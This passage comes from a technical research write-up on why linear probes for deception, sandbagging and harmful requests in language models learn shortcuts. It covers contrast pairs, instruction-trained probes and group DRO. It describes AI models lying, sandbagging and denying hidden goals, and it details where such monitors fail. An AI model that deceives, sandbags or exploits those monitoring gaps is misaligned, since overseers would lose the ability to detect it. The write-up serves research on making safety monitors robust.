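and only the share matters. With |a| = 3 and |b| = 1, the probe keeps ranking conflicting examples the wrong way round until 9(1 − 2p) falls below 1, which means that more than 44% of the training set has to conflict. Ten counterexamples among a thousand aligned examples would achieve practically nothing.

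Logistic regression learns more from the examples it gets wrong. Each example's pull on the probe's weights is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. In the worked example, an aligned example with a score of 5 has a pull of 0.007, while a counterexample on the wrong side of the boundary by 4 has a pull of 0.98, about 150 times as much. Once the probe classifies the aligned examples confidently, adding more of them changes little. This probably explains part of the Redwood result, but it can't explain all of it, because those probes had a strong weight penalty, which pushes logistic regression back towards the difference of means.

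*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) considers an idealised case with no random variation, where every example sits at one of four points. The maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes, then ignores the shortcut completely, however rare the conflicting examples are. But a classifier trained by gradient descent approaches this solution very slowly. It learns the shortcut in its first steps, and the shortcut's relative influence then shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the influence remaining at step 1,000 would not halve until about step 1,000,000.

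Random variation makes the share matter even after training has finished. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derived the weights that a linear network gives to different clusters of examples when it minimises squared error. For clusters in perpendicular directions, the weight on cluster k is

π_k |μ_k| / (σ² + π_k |μ_k|²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k is its centre and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that one cluster holds 90% of the data and another 10%, both centred at a distance of 1. With a variance of 0.01, the larger cluster gets only 1.09 times the weight of the smaller one, so the shares hardly matter. With a variance of 1, it gets 5.2 times the weight.

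A probe with many dimensions can also fit its counterexamples without giving up the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions. One dimension predicted the label perfectly. Another, on ten times the scale, was a shortcut that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. The classifier got every training example right, including the hundred or so exceptions, but scored below 40% on new data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions using the random values in the other 298 dimensions.

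Puli and colleagues also proved that this happens if the shortcut is large enough, the k exceptions make up less than a tenth of the n examples, and the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k log(3n). The last condition depends only logarithmically on the size of the training set, which gives some support to the claim that the number of counterexamples matters more than their share. But it also suggests that the number needed grows with the number of dimensions. A large model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe could memorise many exceptions. Its performance on the counterexamples in its own training set is therefore not a reliable way to judge it.

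A more direct experiment on language models suggests that the share of conflicting examples does matter. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They increased the correlation between two concepts, such as positive sentiment and a scientific topic, by oversampling sentences that had both. The probes' scores kept tracking the right concept up to a correlation of about 0.5, then got worse. For two balanced yes-or-no features, a correlation of 0.5 means that 25% of the examples conflict, and 0.9 means that 5% do. In a pool of 382,459 sentences like theirs, even 5% would be about 19,000 conflicting examples.

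Mueller and colleagues note that, in theory, a couple of conflicting examples would be enough to separate two concepts, but their probes needed far more. The Redwood finding may hold for its own range of dataset sizes and penalties, but adding a fixed few dozen counterexamples to a large dataset may not remove the shortcut.

### When only one kind of counterexample is available

Developers who have never caught their model sandbagging can get only one of the two kinds of counterexample, examples with the shortcut but without the concept.

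The Redwood researchers tested this situation on all 663 pairs. They trained on the two cells of the grid where the features agree and one where they conflict, with labels that followed the weaker feature, and tested on the fourth cell. Adding the conflicting cell shifted the classifier towards the weaker feature for nearly every pair, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically once the gap in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most of the failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. When the shortcut was leetspeak, the extra cell made almost no difference.

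The algebra shows why one extra cell may not be enough. The positive examples still all have the shortcut, so their mean is m + a/2 + b/2. Half of the negative examples now have it too and the other half don't, so it cancels in their mean, which is m − b/2. The difference is

w = a/2 + b

and the probe keeps half of the shortcut's weight. To see whether this is too much, compare an example that has only the concept with one that has only the shortcut. A good probe should give the first a higher score:

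| Training cells, in equal numbers within each class | Probe | Concept-only score minus shortcut-only score, for lengths 3 and 1 | Correct ranking if |
|---|---|---|---|
| two aligned | a + b | −8 | b is longer than a |
| two aligned, one conflicting | a/2 + b | −3.5 | b is at least 0.71 times as long as a |
| all four | b | +1 | always |

The table assumes that a and b are perpendicular. The third cell lowers the strength the concept needs, but only to half the shortcut's strength. A concept with strength 20 can therefore beat a shortcut with strength 35, while a concept with strength 2 loses to a shortcut with strength 5. Weak features can lose even when the difference in strength is small, which would help explain why the failures were concentrated among the safety features.

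A maximum-margin classifier would do better if there were no random variation. The two cells with the shortcut differ only by b and are the closest pair with opposite labels. The widest gap therefore runs along b, and the classifier gets the fourth cell right without training on it. Actual probes probably fall between this ideal and the difference of means.

An older experiment also found that the outcome depends on how hard the concept is to detect. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks on sequences of numbers, using 200,000 examples from the same three cells. The shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. When the target was whether the number 1 appeared, which is equally easy to detect, about 200 shortcut-only examples (0.1%) were enough for the network to learn it perfectly. When the target was whether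 the first and last numbers matched, the network failed even with a large share of shortcut-only examples. Deception may be closer to this harder target.

With all four cells in equal numbers, the shortcut appears equally often in both classes, and the term a cancels. Jayabahu's successful probe was trained on roughly this kind of data, with ally and rival trials together. The algebra also gives a rough explanation for the ally-trained probe's failure. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 between the two probes implies that the prescribed answer moved the final-layer activations 1.4 to 1.6 times as far as the truth did, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

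*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) provides independent evidence from two language models and four pairs of features, such as occupation and gender in biographies. When the two features were correlated in the training data, probes with statistically equivalent AUROCs could differ several-fold in how strongly they responded to the unwanted feature. Training on data without the correlation removed the systematic effect. The correlation in the training set also mattered more than any natural link between the features. For example, probes for the sentiment of Amazon reviews picked up first-person phrasing, which is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, at least as much as negation.

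A developer can compensate for a rare cell by giving its examples more weight, but weighting cannot fill an empty cell. With three cells, the developer can instead change the mix of negative examples. If a share r of them comes from the conflicting cell, the probe is (1 − r)a + b. At r = 1, every example in both classes has the shortcut, so a cancels out even though the fourth cell is still empty. Contrast pairs, which researchers often make by editing one example into another, rely on the same cancellation. It helps with spontaneous sandbagging only if the concept shifts the activations by the same b when the shortcut is absent, and the developer cannot check this with the training data.

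## Contrast pairs: what they hold fixed and what they let through

A contrast pair is two examples that differ in the concept and as little else as possible, such as a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. Training on such pairs removes only shortcuts based on features the two examples share, so if a carelessly built pair also differs in some other way, the probe can learn that difference as a new shortcut.

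The idea of contrast pairs comes from text classification. Around 2019, researchers began paying crowd workers to edit film reviews just enough to turn positive ones negative and negative ones positive. Both versions had the same film, plot and most of the same wording, so a classifier trained on both could no longer succeed by recognising a genre that reviewers tend to like.

### What the subtraction removes

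Suppose that the two members of pair i have the activations

h_i⁺ = t_i + ½(b + c_i) and h_i⁻ = t_i − ½(b + c_i)

where t_i is everything they share, b is the shift caused by the concept, and c_i is whatever else changes along with it. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the pairs gives

average of (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) = b + c̄

where c̄ is the average unintended change. If the harmful request is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, length cancels in c̄. An unintended change does damage only if it mostly goes the same way.

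*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds its directions from about 50 contrast pairs per behaviour. The two versions in each pair share a prompt and template, but one expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it. To check whether the pairs also capture other behaviours, the paper adds the direction to the model's activations and measures what changes. A set of prompts passes only if the intended behaviour changes at least 1.5 times as much as any other.

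The average difference between paired activations equals the difference between the two class means, so shuffling the pairs would give the same probe. Pairing matters because it determines which examples are in the training set. Suppose activations vary with topic along some direction with a standard deviation of 5, and a researcher draws 50 examples of each class independently. The difference between the class means along that direction will then have a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/50) = 1. If the concept vector b has length 1, this chance difference is typically about as large as b, and there may be many such directions. If the researcher instead uses 50 pairs matched on topic, the difference due to topic is zero.

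However, a probe can still respond to a feature that was removed from the average difference. Let a be the shift caused by a feature that either all or none of the training examples have. If the pairs are otherwise clean, the probe is w = b, where b is the shift caused by the concept, and the feature raises a new example's score by b · a. If b has length 1, a has length 3, and the angle between them is 60°, the feature adds 1.5 to the score while the concept adds only 1. The probe then ranks an example with only the unwanted feature above one with only the concept.

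It is better to let such a feature vary from pair to pair while keeping it the same within each pair. The feature then appears equally often in both classes, and logistic regression can turn w away from it, although a plain difference of means still can't.

### Instruction pairs

The two prompts in an instruction pair differ only in whether they tell the model to be honest or deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues insert the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", as the model's response to both. The responses therefore match in topic, wording and truth, and the model wrote neither of them.

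Like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they drop the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true. Truth would cancel anyway, since both members of a pair make the same statement, but whether the statement obeys the instruction would not. In the original recipe, all the statements are true, so each obeys the honest instruction and breaks the deceptive one, and a probe that read whole sentences could learn to detect broken instructions. Cutting the sentences short removes most of this cue.

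The two members of a pair still differ in the wording of the instruction, which can leave traces in the activations of all later tokens. The model is also playing a different character, and the user expects something different from it. If the instruction works as researchers hope, the model's intention differs too. All of these differences occur together in every pair, so the labels don't determine which one the probe learns to detect.

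Jayabahu makes this precise with the formula for how often an instruction label matches actual lying. Let f be the share of statements that are false. Each statement appears under both instructions, so "deceptive instruction" matches "false statement" in

½[(1 − f) + f] = 50%

of cases, whatever f is. The label says nothing about whether the statement is false, as the design intends. But it matches "the prompt asks for deception" in 100% of cases, which is perfect aliasing between the model's intention and the instruction it received.

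Jayabahu also tried instruction pairs in the secret-bit game, using inserted responses that mention no value and so can't be lies. A probe still told the two instructions apart with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. The AUROC was 0.66 to 0.95 on new rounds of the game with newly worded instructions, though that probe also had fewer training examples. A probe can therefore do very well on instruction pairs even when the data contains no lies.

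### Does the probe detect an intention to deceive?

A probe for intent should separate cases where the model lies from cases where it disobeys the same deceptive instruction and tells the truth. Jayabahu trained probes on four wordings of the instructions and tested them on a fifth. Only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers, and the AUROCs on these were 0.607 and 0.080. The samples are small and come from one artificial game, but they provide no evidence that the probe consistently detects lying.

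False alarms also suggest that the probe responds to the role. *Position* reports that deception probes often fire when a model plays an alien or a medieval peasant, whose false statements come from the character's limited knowledge. They also often fire when a model translates a deceptive line that someone else supplied. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction. Both default instructions begin with "Pretend", so pretending doesn't distinguish the two classes in training. But because pretending never varies in the training data, nothing prevents the probe from responding to it.

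Another example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests that the probe may respond to what the user or the role calls for. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The expectation-inverted test deliberately creates the same conflict.

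This could explain why the default probe scored only 0.374 on the "known facts" set from MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. Honest and dishonest responses both come after such pressure, so a probe that detected only the pressure should score about 0.5 or higher. With about 200 responses, 0.374 is roughly three standard errors below 0.5, so the low score is unlikely to be due to chance. The probe seems to respond to something that usually accompanies honesty in this dataset.

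Luikham provides the best evidence that instruction-trained probes detect more than the instruction. The probe that scored 0.918 on spontaneous lies learned from the last token of prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive, before the model had written anything. Luikham then applied it to responses in scenarios with no such instruction. The activations produced by a deceptive instruction must therefore resemble those of a model lying on its own initiative.

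The directions from instructed and spontaneous deception also have similar effects on behaviour. Luikham added each direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios without an instruction to lie, and a judge model rated how far the responses fabricated facts, from 0 to 100. The instructed direction raised the average rating from 6.2 to 84.8, and the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. This result doesn't settle what the instructed direction represents, because a direction that only represented the instruction "deceive the user" would also make the model lie.

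### How much the choice of instruction matters

If a probe learns everything that differs between two instructions, its performance should depend heavily on how the instructions are written. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the instruction pair, the statements used as responses, the layer, and the tokens that the probe reads. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

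| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The choice of statement set made little difference, even though one alternative set contained only the chat's formatting tokens. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes capture the intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. The result fits that view, but it would look the same if the probes were detecting the instruction itself.

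The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They compared only three layers on Gemma, all from the middle to the later part of the model, so the 2.7% doesn't show that layer choice is unimportant in general.

They next looked for better instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 34 pairs that phrase the honest–dishonest contrast in different ways, and 16 that each target one kind of deception, such as white lies, evasion or forgery. They picked the pair that did best on a small validation set and used it on all ten deception datasets, which raised the average AUROC from the default pair's 0.689 to 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best of the 16 targeted pairs separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, a gain of 0.108. These are five of the ten datasets:

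| Dataset | Default pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |

The contrast pairs that work best are often the ones you would expect. On MASK's known facts, the best pair contrasts telling an inconvenient truth with giving the more convenient answer. On sandbagging, a pair about concealment did well.

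But Natarajan and colleagues chose these winners after seeing the test results, so the gain of 0.108 is an upper limit and partly luck. If all 16 pairs were equally good and their errors on a dataset of 200 responses were independent, the best pair would look about 0.07 better than it really was. Errors on the same responses are correlated, so luck probably adds less than that.

Luck doesn't fully explain which pair does best. When we split each dataset in half, the pair that did best on one half also came first on the other in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% for a random choice. But choosing a pair this way requires labelled examples of the deception the probe is meant to catch. Anyone who has those can train on them directly, and probes trained on part of the target dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

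Natarajan and colleagues tested whether one can choose the right contrast pair in advance by having a language model create a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching pair beat the default on 12 of the 16 and ranked among the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. On evasion, hoaxes and forgery, the matching probes had AUROCs of about 0.99, but many of the other probes also did well.

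This is weaker support than it appears, because the test scenarios told the model to engage in the behaviour or to avoid it. The wording was new, but a probe that recognised a request for a behaviour such as evasion would still succeed. A stricter test would be to choose a pair for each of the ten original datasets from its description before measuring the AUROC. Even if that worked, developers would still have to anticipate the kinds of deception their model might use.

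### Editing the request

Researchers can directly change whether a request is harmful by editing its text. The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest share alarming words, but their other words still differ. Tsatsos found that a classifier using only individual words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.679, while prompt length alone gave 0.508, about chance.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tests harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand. The main test set has 70 pairs. Difference-of-means probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca did much worse on these pairs than on ordinary test data, but classifiers trained on the pairs themselves did well:

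| Input | Training data | AUROC on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.535 |
| Activations | other pairs from the same set | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word counts | other pairs from the same set | 0.955 |

The third row shows that the models' activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets, of 120 and 217 pairs. But the fourth row shows that the words alone are nearly enough to tell the requests apart. On the main set, adding activations to the text features did not measurably improve classification.

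The pairs match in topic but evidently not in vocabulary. Harmless requests about malware probably use words like "analyse" and "detect" repeatedly. These words do not cancel, because they always appear on the harmless side. Schwarz checked the pairs with a language model, which labelled the topic as matching in 93% of cases but the form of the request as matching in only 72%.

More careful editing can reduce this problem. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that share a morally loaded verb and differ only in words that have little moral meaning by themselves. Classifiers based on word counts scored only about 0.6 on these pairs, and the probes scored 0.20 to 0.28 higher than the word-based baseline.

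A language model can also introduce a shortcut when it edits only one member of each pair. The words it tends to use, its smoother grammar or its small mistakes then appear in only one class and end up in c̄. For example, the harmless rewrite "How to make a bread" from Wang and colleagues has an odd article that "How to make a bomb" doesn't. If the same model wrote or paraphrased both members, these patterns would appear in both classes. Researchers should also train a word-count classifier on some of the pairs and test it on the rest, as Schwarz did. Human review doesn't guarantee clean pairs, since a reviewer who keeps rejecting drafts may favour certain phrasings for each class.

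Contrast pairs can help train a probe without helping it classify a single request. Schwarz's original probe for Llama scored the harmful request higher in 58 of the 70 pairs (83%), but its AUROC over all the requests was only 0.701. The topic affects both scores in a pair about equally, so comparing them mostly cancels its effect. A monitor receives one request at a time and has no paired request to compare it with, so a harmless request on a dangerous topic can score higher than a harmful one on a mild topic. At the threshold chosen on AdvBench, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

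### Making the same words true and false

A follow-up question can supply the missing comparison. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, take conversations in which the model has given a true or a false answer, and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" They then insert both possible replies:

| First answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| true | honest | lie |
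| false | lie | honest |

Each reply appears once in each class, and so does each kind of first answer. When we subtract the average honest case from the average lie, the replies and first answers cancel, and only the mismatch between them remains. A linear probe can use this mismatch only if the model has already combined the reply with the first answer, as in Jayabahu's queue game.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also balance the length of the conversations and the number of messages. Where the model wrote its own lies, they add examples it did not write, so that authorship can't reveal the label.

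They also use the subtraction when applying the probe. After a new response, they ask the follow-up question, insert "Yes" and "No" in turn, and take the difference between the two probe scores. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as its topic, cancels out. This takes some extra computation, because the monitored model has to process the added question and replies.

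Their strictest comparison keeps every visible word the same. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. With the reasoning removed from the transcripts, a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The probe was a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe would work. The two models also had different training, which may have changed more than whether the denial was a lie.

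### Knowing what to hold fixed

All these designs depend on someone listing the features that might matter. A feature left off the list, such as the role in instruction pairs or the vocabulary in Schwarz's pairs, can still vary with the label.

Some concepts are also hard to isolate by editing text. Replacing a few words can make a request harmless, but no edit to a transcript can turn a spontaneous lie into an otherwise identical honest statement, because the model's belief or its reason for speaking has to change. Researchers have to change the instruction, the situation or the model itself, and each of these changes affects other things too.

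## Group DRO: training for the worst-off group

A dataset not built from contrast pairs may still contain conflicting examples, such as a few honest answers from a model instructed to deceive. Ordinary training often makes little use of them because they are rare. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the training objective so that rare examples can count as much as common ones.

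Developers first divide the training set into groups, each with one label and one value of the shortcut. If the shortcut is the instruction, a deception dataset has four groups: lies and honest answers under each of the two instructions. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO instead looks for

min over w of [max over g of L_g(w)]

where L_g(w) is the average loss of the probe w on group g. If only the proportions of the groups change after training, the average loss on the new data is a weighted average of the L_g, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A low worst-group loss therefore protects against any new mix of the same groups, but not against new kinds of example within a group.

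Researchers first used this objective to handle changes in how common each label or data source is. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to shortcuts and introduced a training algorithm for it that works for large neural networks.

### How the weights move

The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights always add up to 1. Each training step has three parts:

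1. Pick a group at random, pick an example from it, and calculate the loss on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Move w in the direction that reduces the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable. They prove that if the updates are gradual and the loss is convex (so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum), the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The logistic loss of a linear probe is convex.

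Take the earlier example of a shortcut vector a of length 3 and a perpendicular concept vector b of length 1. If a share p of each class is aligned, the difference-of-means probe is w = (2p − 1)a + b. With p = 0.95, an example that has the concept but not the shortcut scores

½(|b|² − 0.9|a|²) = ½(1 − 8.1) = −3.55

and the probe misses it. The logistic loss on that example is 3.58, compared with 0.01 on an aligned one. The average over the whole training set is only 0.19, well below the 0.69 that comes from guessing, so the average hardly reveals the failure. The worst-group loss of 3.58 does.

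If those losses stayed the same, ten updates per group with η = 0.1 would raise each conflicting group's weight from 25% to 49%. In practice, the probe is trained as the weights change, so its loss on the conflicting groups falls and their weights stop rising.

Equal group weights are enough to remove the shortcut in this example. The shortcut then counts equally in both classes, so the a term cancels and w = b. Examples score 0.5 with the concept and −0.5 without it, whether or not the shortcut is present. But the probe becomes noisier, because each conflicting example has to count 19 times as much as an aligned one. An average of 1,000 examples weighted this way is only about as precise as a plain average of 190.

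At p = 1, the conflicting groups are empty. The two remaining groups are the two classes, so group DRO can only balance the classes.

If developers can get shortcut-only examples, group DRO may do better than equal weighting, which leaves half of a in the difference-of-means probe. Suppose that a and b are perpendicular and that random variation is the same in every direction. For a given length of w, each group's loss then depends only on how far its mean lies on the correct side of the threshold, so group DRO maximises the smallest of these distances. The resulting w points along b, as it would for a maximum-margin classifier trained on data without random variation.

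### A probe that fits every group

A probe with thousands of weights can usually fit all of a few hundred training examples, including the rare ones, and push the loss of every group close to zero. The worst-group training loss then barely constrains the choice of probe.

Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem with neural networks on three datasets that have since become standard benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the celebrities are blond men. In MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting contradiction.

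With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly on all three datasets. Accuracy on new examples from the worst group was much lower, until the researchers added a strong weight penalty or stopped training early:

| Dataset | Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
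| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example. In ordinary training, the examples it fits poorly are mostly from the rare group, which is why the penalty lowered accuracy on that group so much on Waterbirds. The same could happen to a safety probe if a developer uses a strong penalty to avoid overfitting but leaves the groups unbalanced.

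Even with a strong penalty, models overfit small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

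Group weights also lose their effect if training on separable data runs for long enough without a penalty, because logistic regression approaches the same maximum-margin direction for any positive group weights. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that linear classifiers on frozen features hadn't reached that direction after ten times the usual number of steps. So whether the weights matter can depend on when training stops. Deleting aligned examples, by contrast, can change the maximum-margin direction itself.

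*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) proposes a partial remedy that needs no group labels. A penalty on large weights favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a small weight there is enough to change the score. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

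Whitening helps only if the shortcut varies more than the concept, which seems likely for weak concepts such as lying. But it can't replace conflicting examples. If every example is aligned and the random variation is the same in all directions, the whitened probe still points along a + b.

### Balancing the groups and retraining the last layer

For a linear probe, group DRO is a way of finding good group weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss for some fixed set of group weights. A developer with four groups could therefore try several sets of weights and compare worst-group accuracy on validation data.

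Equal weights, the obvious first choice, don't always work. In the neural networks, whose loss isn't convex, equal weighting came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that equal weights overemphasised the rare group there at the expense of the others.

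Last-layer retraining is even closer to training a probe. Researchers train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its final layer with a logistic regression fit to the frozen network's features on held-out data. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting, the held-out data contain the same number of examples from each group.

Hill and colleagues found that retraining on held-out data generally helped only if that data was better balanced than the training set. They varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1 in both sets while keeping the amount of data constant. Some earlier results had suggested that retraining helps even when the two sets are equally unbalanced, but the benefit seems to come from the balance. There is therefore no reason to expect a safety probe to improve merely from refitting on fresh data with the same imbalance.

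Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, compare the methods on the original benchmarks and on versions where the rare group itself changes. In the altered CelebA, the blond men in the training set wear no glasses and those in the test set all do. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CelebA with new glasses |
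|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% | not reported |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Balanced last-layer retraining | 90.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Group DRO and retraining each lost about 30 points because of the glasses, even though the label and the shortcut hadn't changed. The drop was smaller on Waterbirds, where the rare group consisted of waterfowl in training and seabirds at test time. After correcting mislabelled species, Jo and colleagues found that group DRO fell from 94.1% to 91.7%.

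Their own method extends group DRO by shifting each example's features a short distance in whichever direction raises the loss, with larger shifts for smaller groups. The classifier then has to work on a region around each rare example. This recovered much of the drop on CelebA, but the resulting 72.1% is still 18 points below the result without glasses.

These changes are small compared with those a deception probe faces. The rare group in its training data might be honest answers in role-play, but in use it would have to recognise honest answers about sandbagging or insider trading.

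### When nobody knows the groups

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example. Deep feature reweighting needs these labels only for the held-out set. Both methods require someone to identify the shortcut first, and identifying the wrong one can cancel the benefit.

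Zhou (2021) shows this with a linear classifier on points in two dimensions, one for the concept and one for the shortcut. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.4%. Group DRO reached 95.8% with the correct groups but only 83.1% with imperfect ones. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy with imperfect groups, because the data has only two dimensions. Sagawa and colleagues report more encouraging results with imperfect groups in supplementary experiments, so some grouping errors seem tolerable. My example of a bad grouping is one with the same proportions of aligned and conflicting examples in every group, because then no choice of group weights can change their balance.

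Several methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice trains a classifier, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Jo and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA for this method, far higher than ordinary training achieves. But researchers usually still choose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they need group labels for that data.

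The approach also needs the first classifier to make enough mistakes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) left Just Train Twice out of one comparison because the classifier's error rate was only about 3%. A probe that fits its training set perfectly makes no mistakes on it, so developers would have to restrict the probe or look for errors on held-out data.

Another way to infer the groups is to train a deliberately biased classifier. *Project Probe Aggregate Efficient Fine Tuning for Group Robustness* (Zhu, 2025) does this for models that process both images and text. It uses the classes' text descriptions to remove class information from the image features, then trains the classifier on what remains. This is harder to do for deception, because removing the concept requires already knowing how the model represents it.

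Ravuru and Srivastava instead look for shortcuts in the text. A language model proposes surface features and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any passage. They keep the features that reliably predict a label, edit them out of some passages, and check whether the classifier's predictions change. The remaining programs then assign every example to groups.

On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, balanced last-layer retraining with these groups raised the worst-group accuracy of BERT, a small language model, from 59.0% to 71.8%. The published result with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%. On MultiNLI, retraining only the last layer lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest a new layer on frozen features can't correct for sentence patterns spread across three classes. Their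 programs also can't detect topic or style, which are among the most plausible shortcuts in safety datasets.

Datasets with several shortcuts are also harder to handle. The image benchmark UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that methods which ask a language model to name the shortcut did worse on UrbanCars than a plain linear classifier on the frozen features. They still did worse when given the correct names. Making a group for every combination of shortcuts and label also quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no shortcuts and a yes-or-no label make 2,048 groups, which is more than the number of examples in many probe datasets.

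Wrong labels do the most damage in rare groups. Suppose a model answers honestly 3% of the time when instructed to deceive, and a judge mislabels 3% of all the model's answers. Half of the answers in the "honest despite the instruction" group are then lies. A good probe has a high loss on these mislabeled answers, so group DRO keeps giving the group more weight.

Cao, Li and Karmalkar, in *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron*, address this problem for a single artificial neuron, which closely resembles a linear probe because it applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. They penalise group weights that are far from equal, and prove that their algorithm stays within a constant factor of the best achievable result even when some labels are arbitrarily wrong.

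### What this means for safety probes

Searches up to December 2026 found no direct test of group DRO on a language-model safety probe. Researchers who study probes that fail to transfer have mostly tried other remedies, such as selecting components, as Yoo and Skapars do.

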